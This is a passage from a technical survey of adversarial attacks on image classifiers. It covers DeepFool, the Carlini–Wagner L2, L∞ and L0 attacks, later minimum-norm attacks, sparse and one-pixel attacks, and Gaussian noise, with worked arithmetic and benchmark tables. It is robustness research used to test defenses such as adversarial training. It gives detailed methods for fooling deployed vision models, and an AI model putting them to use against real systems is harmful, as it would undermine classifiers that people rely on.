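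For each c, the attack runs L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. This version also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The procedure would find the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation.

Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried. They measured each perturbation by its root-mean-square change per pixel. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the average was 0.058, or an L2 length of about 1.6. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, it was 0.0065, or less than two brightness levels out of 255. The search is slow because every value of c requires a new optimisation.

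### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) avoids the search over c by treating the network as linear, because the smallest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's decision has a simple formula.

Suppose a classifier with two classes computes f(x) = w·x + b and chooses the class by the sign of f(x). The boundary between the classes is where f equals zero, so to reach it the perturbation must satisfy w·δ = −f(x). As with the linear score earlier, the most efficient L2 perturbation is a multiple of the gradient, which here is w, and solving for the multiple gives

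δ = −f(x)w / ‖w‖²

with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖. For w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 2, ‖w‖² is 25, so δ = −2 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.24, −0.32), with length 0.4. This changes f by 3 × (−0.24) + 4 × (−0.32) = −2, exactly enough to reach zero.

An L∞ version moves every feature by the same amount, |f(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, that is 2/7, or about 0.286 per feature, compared with a largest change of 0.32 in the L2 solution.

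#### Curved boundaries and many classes

A deep network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of f at the current image, takes the step and repeats. For example, a classifier with one feature and f(x) = 4x² − 1 has a boundary at x = 0.5. At x = 1, f is 3 and the slope is 8, so the first step goes to 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. The next two go to 0.5125 and 0.5002. The steps get closer to the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool finally multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02, which moves x to about 0.49, on the other side.

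With more than two classes, DeepFool calculates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class k. If c is now the original class, this distance is

|fₖ(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇fₖ(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖

and the step goes towards the nearest boundary. That need not be the boundary with the second-highest class. In the earlier example, the logits for cat, dog and ship were 2, 1 and 0. If the gradient difference has length 2 for dog and 10 for ship, the distances are 1/2 = 0.5 and 2/10 = 0.2, so DeepFool heads for ship.

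Like JSMA, DeepFool needs the derivatives for every class it considers, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The CleverHans version therefore lets the user limit the number of classes. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that the attack is untargeted, meaning the attacker can't specify which class the network should predict.

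DeepFool doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation, because each step takes the shortest route from the current image to the estimated boundary, and the steps combined may not be the shortest route from the original image. The published algorithm also has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

#### Results

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 length of the perturbation by that of the image. The table gives the average ratio, with the time per image in brackets.

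| | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | not tested | 0.047 (0.08 s) |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps, and it found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS in a small fraction of the time. The comparison with FGSM is less fair, because FGSM used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and its steps suit L∞ better than L2. Under L∞, the gap on the MNIST network is narrower, with perturbations of 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for FGSM.

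The same paper shows that accurate distances matter for training. Five extra passes of training on DeepFool images raised the average distance to the boundary by about 50% on the MNIST networks, while training on FGSM images sometimes lowered it. The likely reason is that FGSM's perturbations were too large, since tripling the length of DeepFool's also made training less effective. But the paper also used DeepFool to measure the improvement, so a stronger attack might have shown a smaller gain.

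### The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner used the weighted sum again in attacks that also broke defensive distillation. They changed the loss, the method of keeping pixel values valid, and the search for the weight c.

Their loss is based on the logits Z instead of the probabilities. For a target class t and an altered image x′, it is

g(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

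The inner difference is the margin by which the strongest other class beats the target. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is dog, with logit 1, the margin is 2 − 1 = 1. It becomes negative once dog has the highest logit. The constant κ, called the confidence, sets the point at which the loss stops falling. At κ = 0, the setting in Carlini and Wagner's main tests, the loss reaches zero when the target ties with the strongest other class, and after that only the distance matters. At κ = 5, the loss keeps falling until dog leads by 5. This makes the perturbation larger but the wrong prediction more confident, which is useful for fooling a different network.

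To keep pixels valid, the attack optimises a new variable u, with one entry per feature, and computes the image from it:

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ᵢ lies between 0 and 1 whatever the value of uᵢ. For example, u = 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, u = 1 gives 0.88 and u = −3 gives 0.0025. A completely black or white pixel would need an infinite u, so the code uses a very slightly wider range. The full problem has no remaining constraints:

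minimise ‖½(tanh(u) + 1) − x‖₂² + c × g(½(tanh(u) + 1)) over u

Carlini and Wagner solved their optimisation problem with Adam, an optimiser common in network training. The attack uses binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. When comparing losses, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or up to 200,000 steps per image and target. Choosing the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. The final attack also starts from several random points near the original image, in case one search gets stuck.

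The attack also has to round its result to the whole numbers that image files store. The perturbations are so small that rounding can make the attack fail. When it did, a search that changed one pixel value at a time always restored the adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner counted successes only after rounding, a step most earlier work had ignored.

#### Why the margin beats cross-entropy

Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses with three ways of keeping pixels valid, and the choice of loss mattered much more. With a random target on MNIST, the logit margin gave an average distance of 3.47 with the tanh variable and 3.41 with ordinary clipping, so tanh is convenient but not essential. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss −log Fₜ, gave 4.35 with tanh. A margin between probabilities instead of logits succeeded on only 44% of attempts. (These distances are well above the attack's final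 results below, possibly because they are squared.) Cross-entropy was the worst only among the losses that succeeded every time, although Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of all seven.

The linear classifier from the DeepFool example shows one advantage of the margin. The margin is the original class's logit minus the target's. It starts at 2 and falls to 2 − 5r after the attacker moves a distance r along the shortest route to the boundary, which is at r = 0.4. The attacker minimises r² + c × max(2 − 5r, 0) with the margin, or r² + c × log(1 + exp(2 − 5r)) with cross-entropy. The best r for each c is as follows.

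| c | Logit margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 (fails) | 0.19 (fails) |
| 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.03 |

The margin loss gives the smallest perturbation for any c above 0.16, because it stops falling at the boundary. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the wrong answer becomes more confident, so it gives the smallest perturbation only at c = 0.32. On a real network, a large c makes the margin attack worse too, because the loss, not the distance, determines the first steps. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but produced longer perturbations.

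Carlini and Wagner instead argue that no single c suits the whole search, reporting that the gradient of cross-entropy averages 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. Their argument fits losses that use the target's probability directly, but not −log Fₜ. Taking the logarithm divides the derivative by Fₜ, which cancels the factor of Fₜ that makes it tiny, unless rounding has already turned the probability into zero. The argument does hold for an untargeted attack that lowers log F for the correct class, because its gradient is tiny when that class starts with a probability near 1. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem and adds that the untargeted loss has no lower limit, so it can come to outweigh the distance.

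### The L∞ version

Replacing L2 with L∞ in the weighted sum works badly, because L∞ depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, the distance term penalizes only the first change. The second may then become the larger one, and the search goes back and forth between the two.

Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c × g(x + δ) + the sum of max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0) over all features i

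The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the solution keeps all changes below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer find such a solution. The constant c starts at a very low value and is doubled until the attack succeeds.

### The 2016 comparison

Carlini and Wagner compared these attacks with earlier ones on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, using networks with accuracies of 99.5% and 80%. They counted any perturbation that reached the target class as a success, however large. For FGSM and the basic iterative method, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. The table shows the average distance over successful attempts when the target was the easiest wrong class, a random one or the hardest, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

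| | MNIST, easiest | MNIST, random | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L2** | | | | | | |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 2.11 | – | – | 0.85 | – | – |
| **L∞** | | | | | | |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| FGSM | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | – (0%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
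| Basic iterative method | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

DeepFool is untargeted, so it has results only for the easiest class. Its perturbations were about 1.6 times as long as those of the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST and five times as long on CIFAR-10. But the Carlini–Wagner attack was run against all nine wrong classes and only the best result was kept, while DeepFool runs once and takes a few steps. The Carlini–Wagner L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks.

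The CIFAR-10 figures for the easiest class also include images that the network already misclassifies, about a fifth of the total, which need no change. Leaving them out would raise 0.17 to about 0.21.

Under L∞, the Carlini–Wagner attack's advantage is mostly over FGSM. Even with a free choice of ε, FGSM reached a random target class on only 42% of MNIST images and never reached the hardest one, because it moves in a single direction, which often doesn't lead to the target at any distance. The basic iterative method always succeeded, at distances close to those of Carlini–Wagner. For the easiest class on CIFAR-10 its distance was smaller, 0.0078 against 0.0092, although Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks found closer adversarial examples on every dataset.

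Carlini and Wagner also attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. The average L2 distance was 0.32 for an untargeted attack, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. Under L∞, an untargeted attack needed a change of 0.004, about one brightness level. They write that changing the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to obtain any desired label, but their targeted attacks needed larger changes on average, 0.006 (about 1.5 levels) for a random target and 0.01 (about 2.5 levels) for the least likely one.

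### Later minimum-norm attacks

This comparison is now out of date. Later attacks have improved mainly by reducing the computation spent on finding c. Rony and colleagues found that the best value of c on MNIST varied by image from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

Their attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), does not use the constant c. Each round takes a step of fixed length along the gradient and then rescales the whole perturbation to a length ε. It multiplies ε by 1 − γ if the current image fools the network and by 1 + γ if not. Near the boundary, ε alternately shrinks and grows. With γ = 0.05, each pair of rounds multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the length slowly falls while the steps continue to improve the direction. An untargeted attack on 1,000 ImageNet images took less than 10 minutes, compared with over 35 hours for Carlini–Wagner, and found smaller perturbations.

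DDN works only for L2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to L0, L1 and L∞ with the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN). Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets ε to the perturbation's current length plus an estimate of the remaining distance, which is the logit margin divided by the size of its gradient, as in DeepFool. Afterwards ε shrinks or grows as in DDN, but by ever smaller amounts. FMN also shortens the perturbation only when it exceeds ε, whereas DDN always rescales it to length ε. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes FMN's settings, starts with no limit on ε so that the first steps can explore freely.

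Pintor and colleagues tested untargeted L2 attacks on 1,000 MNIST images with about 1,000 forward passes per run. They ran each attack with 10 to 16 settings or starting points per image and kept the best result. They attacked two networks, one with the same design as in the 2016 comparison and the other Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The table gives the median distance and, in brackets, the number of passes needed to get within 10% of the final distance.

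| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.49 (110) | 4.22 (799) |
| DDN | 1.46 (12) | 1.71 (136) |
| Fast adaptive boundary attack | 1.45 (14) | 1.36 (60) |
| Brendel–Bethge attack | 1.43 (20) | 1.34 (24) |
| FMN | 1.41 (16) | 1.23 (94) |

The fast adaptive boundary and Brendel–Bethge attacks move along the boundary towards the point closest to the original image. On the ordinary network, all five distances are within 6% of one another, so the newer attacks, though much faster, barely improve on the distance from the 2016 attack. On the adversarially trained network, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations are more than three times as long as FMN's. Part of that gap comes from stopping early, because the limit on passes allowed only 250 steps for each value of c instead of the original 10,000.

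FMN's advantage is smaller under L∞. Its median distance on the ordinary network was 0.134, compared with 0.138 for both boundary attacks. On the adversarially trained network, the Brendel–Bethge attack did slightly better than FMN.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) gave every attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored each attack by how close its distances came to the smallest found by any tested attack, with 100% for a perfect match. Across five CIFAR-10 networks, DDN scored 92.9% under L2, FMN 90.8% and the best-known library version of DeepFool, in Foolbox, 40.6%. The creators of DDN and FMN helped to write the benchmark, but an adaptive version of PGD from another group tied with DDN. That attack normally works within a fixed distance ε, and was turned into a minimum-norm attack by searching for the smallest ε at which it succeeded.

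The Carlini–Wagner attack is still effective when implemented well. On an undefended network, five implementations of it scored between 65.3% and 96.0%, compared with 98.0% for DDN.

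## Other attacks that change only a few pixels

JSMA is one of several sparse attacks, which limit the number of changed features (L0) instead of the size of each change. None of these attacks can minimize L0 directly by gradient descent, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. For example, if the attacker reduces a change from 0.2 to 0.19, L0 stays the same. It falls by one only when the change reaches exactly zero.

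The attacker also has to choose which pixels to change. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of them. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) point out in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest successful set is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

PGD can stay within an L0 budget by resetting all but the largest changes to zero after each step. In this version, called PGD₀, changes to the other pixels can't build up from one step to the next. Zhong and Liu (2024) found in *Sparse-PGD* that PGD₀ easily gets stuck.

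JSMA adds pixels to the perturbation two at a time, choosing the pair with the highest saliency at each step, instead of directly minimising the number of changed pixels (L0). Other attacks remove pixels from a perturbation that already fools the network, replace L0 with a function that is easier to minimise, or fix the number of pixels and search for a better set.

### The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack

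Carlini and Wagner built their targeted, white-box L0 attack on top of their L2 attack:

1. Allow changes to every pixel.
2. Run the L2 attack on the allowed pixels to get a perturbation δ that reaches the target class.
3. Compute the gradient g of the attack's loss at the altered image. For each allowed pixel i, −gᵢδᵢ estimates how much its change has lowered the loss.
4. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and remove it from the allowed set.
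5. Go back to step 2, starting from the previous solution. When the L2 attack fails, keep the last perturbation that worked.

(The paper selects the smallest gᵢδᵢ, but a useful pixel lowers the loss and makes this product negative, so the rule needs the minus sign.)

Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.3 and lowers the loss at a rate of 0.1, while another has changed by 0.1 and lowers it at a rate of 0.8. Their contributions are 0.03 and 0.08, so the attack removes the first pixel even though it changed three times as much. When Carlini and Wagner instead removed the pixel with the smallest change, the attack ended up changing 1.5 times as many pixels.

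JSMA starts with an unchanged image and selects pixels without accounting for which others it will change later. The Carlini–Wagner attack starts with a perturbation that already fools the network, evaluates each pixel's contribution to it, and adjusts all the remaining changes after each removal. The search is still greedy because removed pixels are never restored, so it may miss a smaller set that also works.

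All attacks reached every target, except JSMA with logits, which reached 98% of the hardest targets on MNIST. The average number of changes for each attack is given below.

| | MNIST, easiest | MNIST, random | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA, logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
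| JSMA, softmax | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |

For a random target, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16 changes on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 56 and 58 for JSMA with logits. The Carlini–Wagner attack also worked on ImageNet, where it changed 410 of 89,401 pixels on average for a random target and 48 when untargeted.

The Carlini–Wagner attack finds smaller perturbations than JSMA but takes longer. Carlini and Wagner report that it was 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised version of JSMA. Combey and colleagues, citing the same paper, give the factor as 20. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, their weighted and Taylor versions of JSMA were more than 50 times faster than the Carlini–Wagner attack.

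### Counting colour channels or whole pixels

The MNIST figures are easy to compare because each pixel has only one value. On CIFAR-10, JSMA counts every changed colour channel, whereas Carlini and Wagner normally count whole pixels. They write that they evaluated JSMA under both rules, but they report only one figure per test and do not specify which rule it uses.

The comparison of 13 with 58 depends on whether each number counts pixels or channel values. If JSMA's 58 changes are channel values, they could lie in as few as 20 pixels. If the Carlini–Wagner attack's 13 changes are whole pixels, the real gap might then be 13 pixels to 20. The MNIST result is therefore safer evidence that the Carlini–Wagner attack finds much sparser perturbations.

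The size of a budget also depends on whether it counts pixels or channel values, since a limit of 24 pixels lets the attacker change 72 values. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, ran the same random-search attack under both rules on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L1 perturbations. The network's error rate was 81.0% when the attack could change 24 pixels and 38.3% when it could change 24 channel values.

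### The one-pixel attack

When an attack may change only one pixel, the number of possible sets of pixels is no longer a problem. If each channel of the pixel may only be set to 0 or 1, a CIFAR-10 image allows 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 changes, few enough to try them all. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) allowed any colour, which gives about 17 billion possibilities, and searched them with differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions without using gradients.

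Each candidate consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the attack starts with 400 candidates. Differential evolution typically creates a new candidate by adding part of the difference between two candidates to a third. For example, adding half the difference between (20, 8, 100, 60, 30) and (16, 4, 60, 20, 10) to (10, 12, 200, 40, 0) gives (12, 14, 220, 60, 10).

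The attacker then applies the new candidate to the image and queries the network. In an untargeted attack, the new candidate replaces its parent if it gives the correct class a lower probability. The attack needs only the class probabilities, so it also works on models without a usable gradient.

Changing one pixel fooled AlexNet on 16.04% of ImageNet test images, with an average confidence of only 22.91% in the wrong class. In the best-known result, Su and colleagues report success on 68.36% of CIFAR-10 images from a test set on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, the success rates for three networks were lower, at 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%, according to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023).

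A single pixel of a very different colour can be easy to see, so *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) changes five pixels and scores each candidate attack partly on how visible its changes are. The average change was 19.39 brightness levels per channel.

### SparseFool

*SparseFool* (2018), an untargeted white-box attack from two of DeepFool's creators and a colleague, minimises the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, instead of L0. If the boundary between two classes is flat, the smallest L1 perturbation is usually sparse. Each unit of change achieves most in the feature with the largest derivative, so the attacker uses up that feature's range before changing another. The attack works as follows:

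1. Run DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary.
2. Treat the boundary as flat and use the gradient at that point to determine its direction.
3. Change the feature with the largest derivative until the image reaches the flat boundary or the feature reaches 0 or 1.
4. If the image has not reached the boundary, continue with the next-largest derivative.
5. If the network still predicts the original class, repeat the process from the new image.

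Suppose the gradient is again g = (0.5, −0.3, 0.1), the image has values (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), and crossing the boundary requires a gain of 0.6. Raising the first feature from 0.2 to 1 gains 0.4. Lowering the second from 0.9 to about 0.23 gains the remaining 0.2, so the third feature does not change.

In *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), SparseFool's perturbations on MNIST were 2.9 times sparser than JSMA's, and the attack was 4.7 times faster. On ImageNet it changed an average of 0.21% of the pixels and took seven seconds per image.

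SparseFool was not designed for a fixed pixel budget and does less well with one. Zhong and Liu let it change up to 20 pixels per image when attacking an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 93.9% accuracy. The network still classified 17.5% of images correctly, while two newer attacks reduced its accuracy to zero.

### σ-zero

The σ-zero attack keeps L0 as its goal but replaces the count with a smooth function. Each feature contributes

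δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

to the total, with σ = 0.001:

| Change to the feature | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.996 |

The sum is close to the true count when most changes are either zero or large, and it has a gradient. This gradient is about a thousand times larger for a change of 0.01 than for a change of 0.5, so minimising the sum removes small changes and hardly affects large ones.

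This untargeted white-box attack adds the smooth count, divided by the number of features, to the logit margin between the correct class and the strongest wrong class. The margin term stays at zero once the network is fooled, after which only the count matters, so the attacker does not have to search for a weight c. In each of up to 1,000 rounds, the attack:

1. computes the gradient of this sum and rescales it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1;
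2. takes a step that lowers the sum and clips the image to valid values;
3. sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero;
4. raises τ if the altered image fools the network, and lowers it otherwise.

The threshold starts at 0.3, and the steps shrink over time. The attack returns the successful perturbation with the fewest changed features. The threshold is essential. Cinà and colleagues found that with the smooth count alone, the attack changes every feature slightly.

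On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18, σ-zero succeeded on 82.6% of images with at most 24 changed channel values, and the median number of changed values was 5. The success rate and the median include images that the network already misclassifies. The Brendel–Bethge attack, started from an image that already fooled the network, changed a median of 7 values and took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero.

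*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses another smooth version of L0, which can count channel values, whole pixels or groups of pixels.

### Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu's attack works within a fixed budget of k pixels. It represents the perturbation as a set of colour changes p multiplied by a mask m, which is 1 for the k chosen pixels and 0 for the rest. This separates the choice of pixels from the choice of colours:

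1. Give every pixel a random score and a random colour change.
2. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image.
4. Update the colours with a PGD step based on the signs of the gradient, limited only by the valid range.
5. Update the scores with a gradient step, and return to step 2.

Selecting the top k pixels has no useful derivative, so the attack ignores the selection when computing the gradient of the scores, much as Athalye and colleagues ignored rounding when they attacked defenses that mask gradients. The score of a pixel outside the mask can therefore keep rising until the pixel enters the mask. If the mask stays the same for three rounds without success, the attack draws new random scores.

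One version of Sparse-PGD updates only the colours of the chosen pixels. A second version updates the colours of all pixels, so a pixel may already have a useful colour when the attack chooses it. Both versions are white-box attacks, and each reduced the accuracy of the ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 93.9% to zero with 20 pixels.

### Sparse-RS

Croce and colleagues use no gradients at all. Their attack needs only the network's class scores:

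1. Choose k pixels at random and set each channel of each pixel to 0 or 1 at random.
2. Replace some of the chosen pixels with others, again with random extreme colours.
3. Keep the replacement only if it lowers the margin between the correct class and the strongest wrong class.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the network makes a mistake or the queries run out, replacing fewer pixels as the search goes on.

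Sparse-RS raised the error rate of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet to 98.2% by changing 50 of the 50,176 pixels in each image, using at most 10,000 queries per image. That rate includes images the network misclassified without any attack. PGD₀, which used the network's gradients, reached 87.0%.

In the same test, Croce and colleagues also tried a version of JSMA on large images. They replaced the Jacobian with the gradient of one loss and chose the best individual pixels, which avoids the search over pairs. The error rate was 42.6%, which is far behind Sparse-RS but better than the complete failure that Carlini and Wagner recorded for JSMA on ImageNet.

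Pixle, another black-box attack, rearranges pixel values that are already in the image. In *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition*, El Khayati, Semma and colleagues (2026) report success rates of at least 94% in seven of eight tests on small networks, but only 11.44% in the eighth. They give no limit on the number of changed pixels, so these results are hard to compare with those of the other attacks.

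### The strongest sparse attacks in 2026

Neither Sparse-PGD nor Sparse-RS is always the stronger attack. Zhong and Liu therefore combined both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in sparse-AutoAttack, which succeeds on an image if any of the three does.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) explains why gradients are sometimes unhelpful in these attacks. On nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On two ImageNet networks, the pixels ranked best by the gradient were predicted to lower the correct class's margin by 0.07 to 0.08, but on average they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. Large steps carry the same risk in JSMA, which keeps every change whether or not it helped.

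The paper's own attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), uses gradients to suggest changes but tests each one before keeping it. It works like Sparse-RS, with these differences:

- It is more likely to add pixels that the gradient favours and to drop those that seem to contribute least.
- It uses the signs of the gradient to set each channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1.
- After a rejected change, it avoids suggesting the same pixels again until it has accepted another change.

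The test before acceptance matters most. Without it, GRS left between 9.1 and 29.2 percentage points more images correctly classified.

GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one point of it in 17 of 18 main tests, and significantly stronger in eight. It used less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation. The following table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks under each attack when it could change 20 pixels. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The Sparse-PGD column uses the better of its two versions for each network.

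| Type of adversarial training | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (five networks) | 8.7–10.0% | 5.8–16.3% | 5.2–8.9% | 3.1–8.5% | 18.8–28.3% |
| L2 (four networks) | 5.8–15.4% | 10.9–18.2% | 4.7–13.7% | 6.4–11.8% | 26.9–37.1% |
| Sparse, standard method | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 78.4% |
| Sparse, TRADES method | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 85.8% |

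The weak results for σ-zero seem to conflict with those of its creators. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 24 channel values, they measured success rates of 77.1% for σ-zero, 72.5% for Sparse-RS and 66.4% for the better version of Sparse-PGD. Part of the difference is probably due to whether the budget counts pixels or channel values. When it counts pixels, changing all three channels of a pixel uses no more of the budget than changing one, but σ-zero does not exploit this because it minimises the number of changed channel values. It also looks for the smallest perturbation instead of using the whole budget.

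When the budget counts whole pixels, GRS is therefore the best choice among these attacks if gradients are available, and Sparse-RS if they are not. When the budget counts individual channel values, the evidence favours σ-zero, although no test has compared it with GRS under that kind of budget.

These attacks are also much stronger than the fast versions of JSMA. FastJSMA succeeded on 44% of CIFAR-10 images when allowed to change eight pixels. With the same limit, an earlier version of GRS reduced a similar ordinary network's accuracy to 0.7%, though it could take 10,000 steps per image.

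### Does L∞ training help?

Networks trained against L∞ attacks have little resistance to the strongest sparse attacks when these can change 20 pixels, about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image. Four of the five such networks in the table correctly classify between 84.6% and 92.4% of unaltered images, according to Zhong and Liu, but at most 5.0% of images under the GRS attack.

L∞ training does help against smaller budgets. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports the following accuracies under sparse-AutoAttack for two networks of the same design:

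| Changed pixels | Ordinary training | L∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7% | 44.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 23.6% |

On ImageNet, three convolutional networks trained against L∞ attacks kept between 4.0% and 7.7% accuracy when GRS changed 50 pixels, hardly more than the 3.3% of an ordinary ResNet-50. XCiT, a transformer also trained against L∞ attacks, kept 26.4%.

The limited protection is not surprising, because adversarial training works mainly against changes within the perturbation budget used in training, and sparse attacks change individual values by far more than 8/255.

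Training on sparse perturbations helps far more. Zhong and Liu used Sparse-PGD to generate training images and combined it with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also encourages similar outputs for the original and altered images. The network kept 58.0% accuracy under GRS. Testing with Sparse-PGD alone would have overstated its robustness, giving 80.5%, because the network had learned to resist the attack used in its training better than others.

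## Gaussian noise as a perturbation

All the attacks described so far use the network's derivatives or outputs to choose a perturbation. Additive Gaussian noise uses neither. It adds an independent random number to every feature and clips the result to the valid range:

x′ᵢ = clip(xᵢ + σzᵢ, 0, 1)

Each zᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so σ sets the strength of the noise. Before clipping, about 68% of the features change by less than σ and about 95% by less than 2σ.

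Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, includes this method as GN, with a default σ of 0.1. Users have to supply a network, as they do for every attack in the library, but the code never uses it to make a prediction. Labels are optional and have no effect.

### Repeated draws and rising noise levels

One draw of noise rarely fools a network, so some libraries try many. Foolbox, another attack library, has a version that draws noise 100 times by default and rescales each draw to a chosen L2 length instead of fixing σ. If a single draw has a 1% chance of fooling the network, the chance that at least one of 100 draws does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A success rate for noise therefore means little without the number of draws. Repetition also changes the threat model, because the attacker has to see the predicted label to know which draw worked.

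Other implementations search for the weakest noise that fools the network. The older version in Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* tries up to 1,000 noise levels between 0 and 1, in rising order, and stops when the network misclassifies the image. Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.additive_noise* (2019) does the same with up to 10,000 levels. Both draw new noise at each level, so the search has many chances to find a sample that happens to fool the network. It usually stops well below the level at which noise fools the network half the time, and another run may stop at a different level.

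Baidu's code also multiplies the noise by its level ε twice, apparently by mistake. For pixels between 0 and 1, the standard deviation σ is therefore ε²/√3 instead of ε/√3. At ε = 0.5, σ is 0.14 instead of 0.29, so the reported level doesn't give σ directly.

### How large the noise is

For an MNIST image and σ = 0.1, the noise has these sizes before clipping:

- L0 is 784, because every pixel changes.
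- L2 is about 2.8. The squared changes average σ² = 0.01, so they add up to about 7.84, and the square root is σ√n = 0.1 × 28.
- L∞ is usually a little over 0.3, because the most extreme of 784 draws typically lies about 3.3 standard deviations from zero.

Clipping makes the perturbation smaller. A black pixel can't become darker, so about half the black pixels stay the same. In an image with 600 black pixels and 184 mid-grey ones, only about 484 pixels change, and the L2 length falls to about 2.2. Foolbox therefore offers clipping-aware versions, which use a method from *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) to rescale the noise so that it has the chosen length after clipping. Without this correction, the noise in an equal-length comparison is shorter than the chosen length.

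### Why random directions do so little

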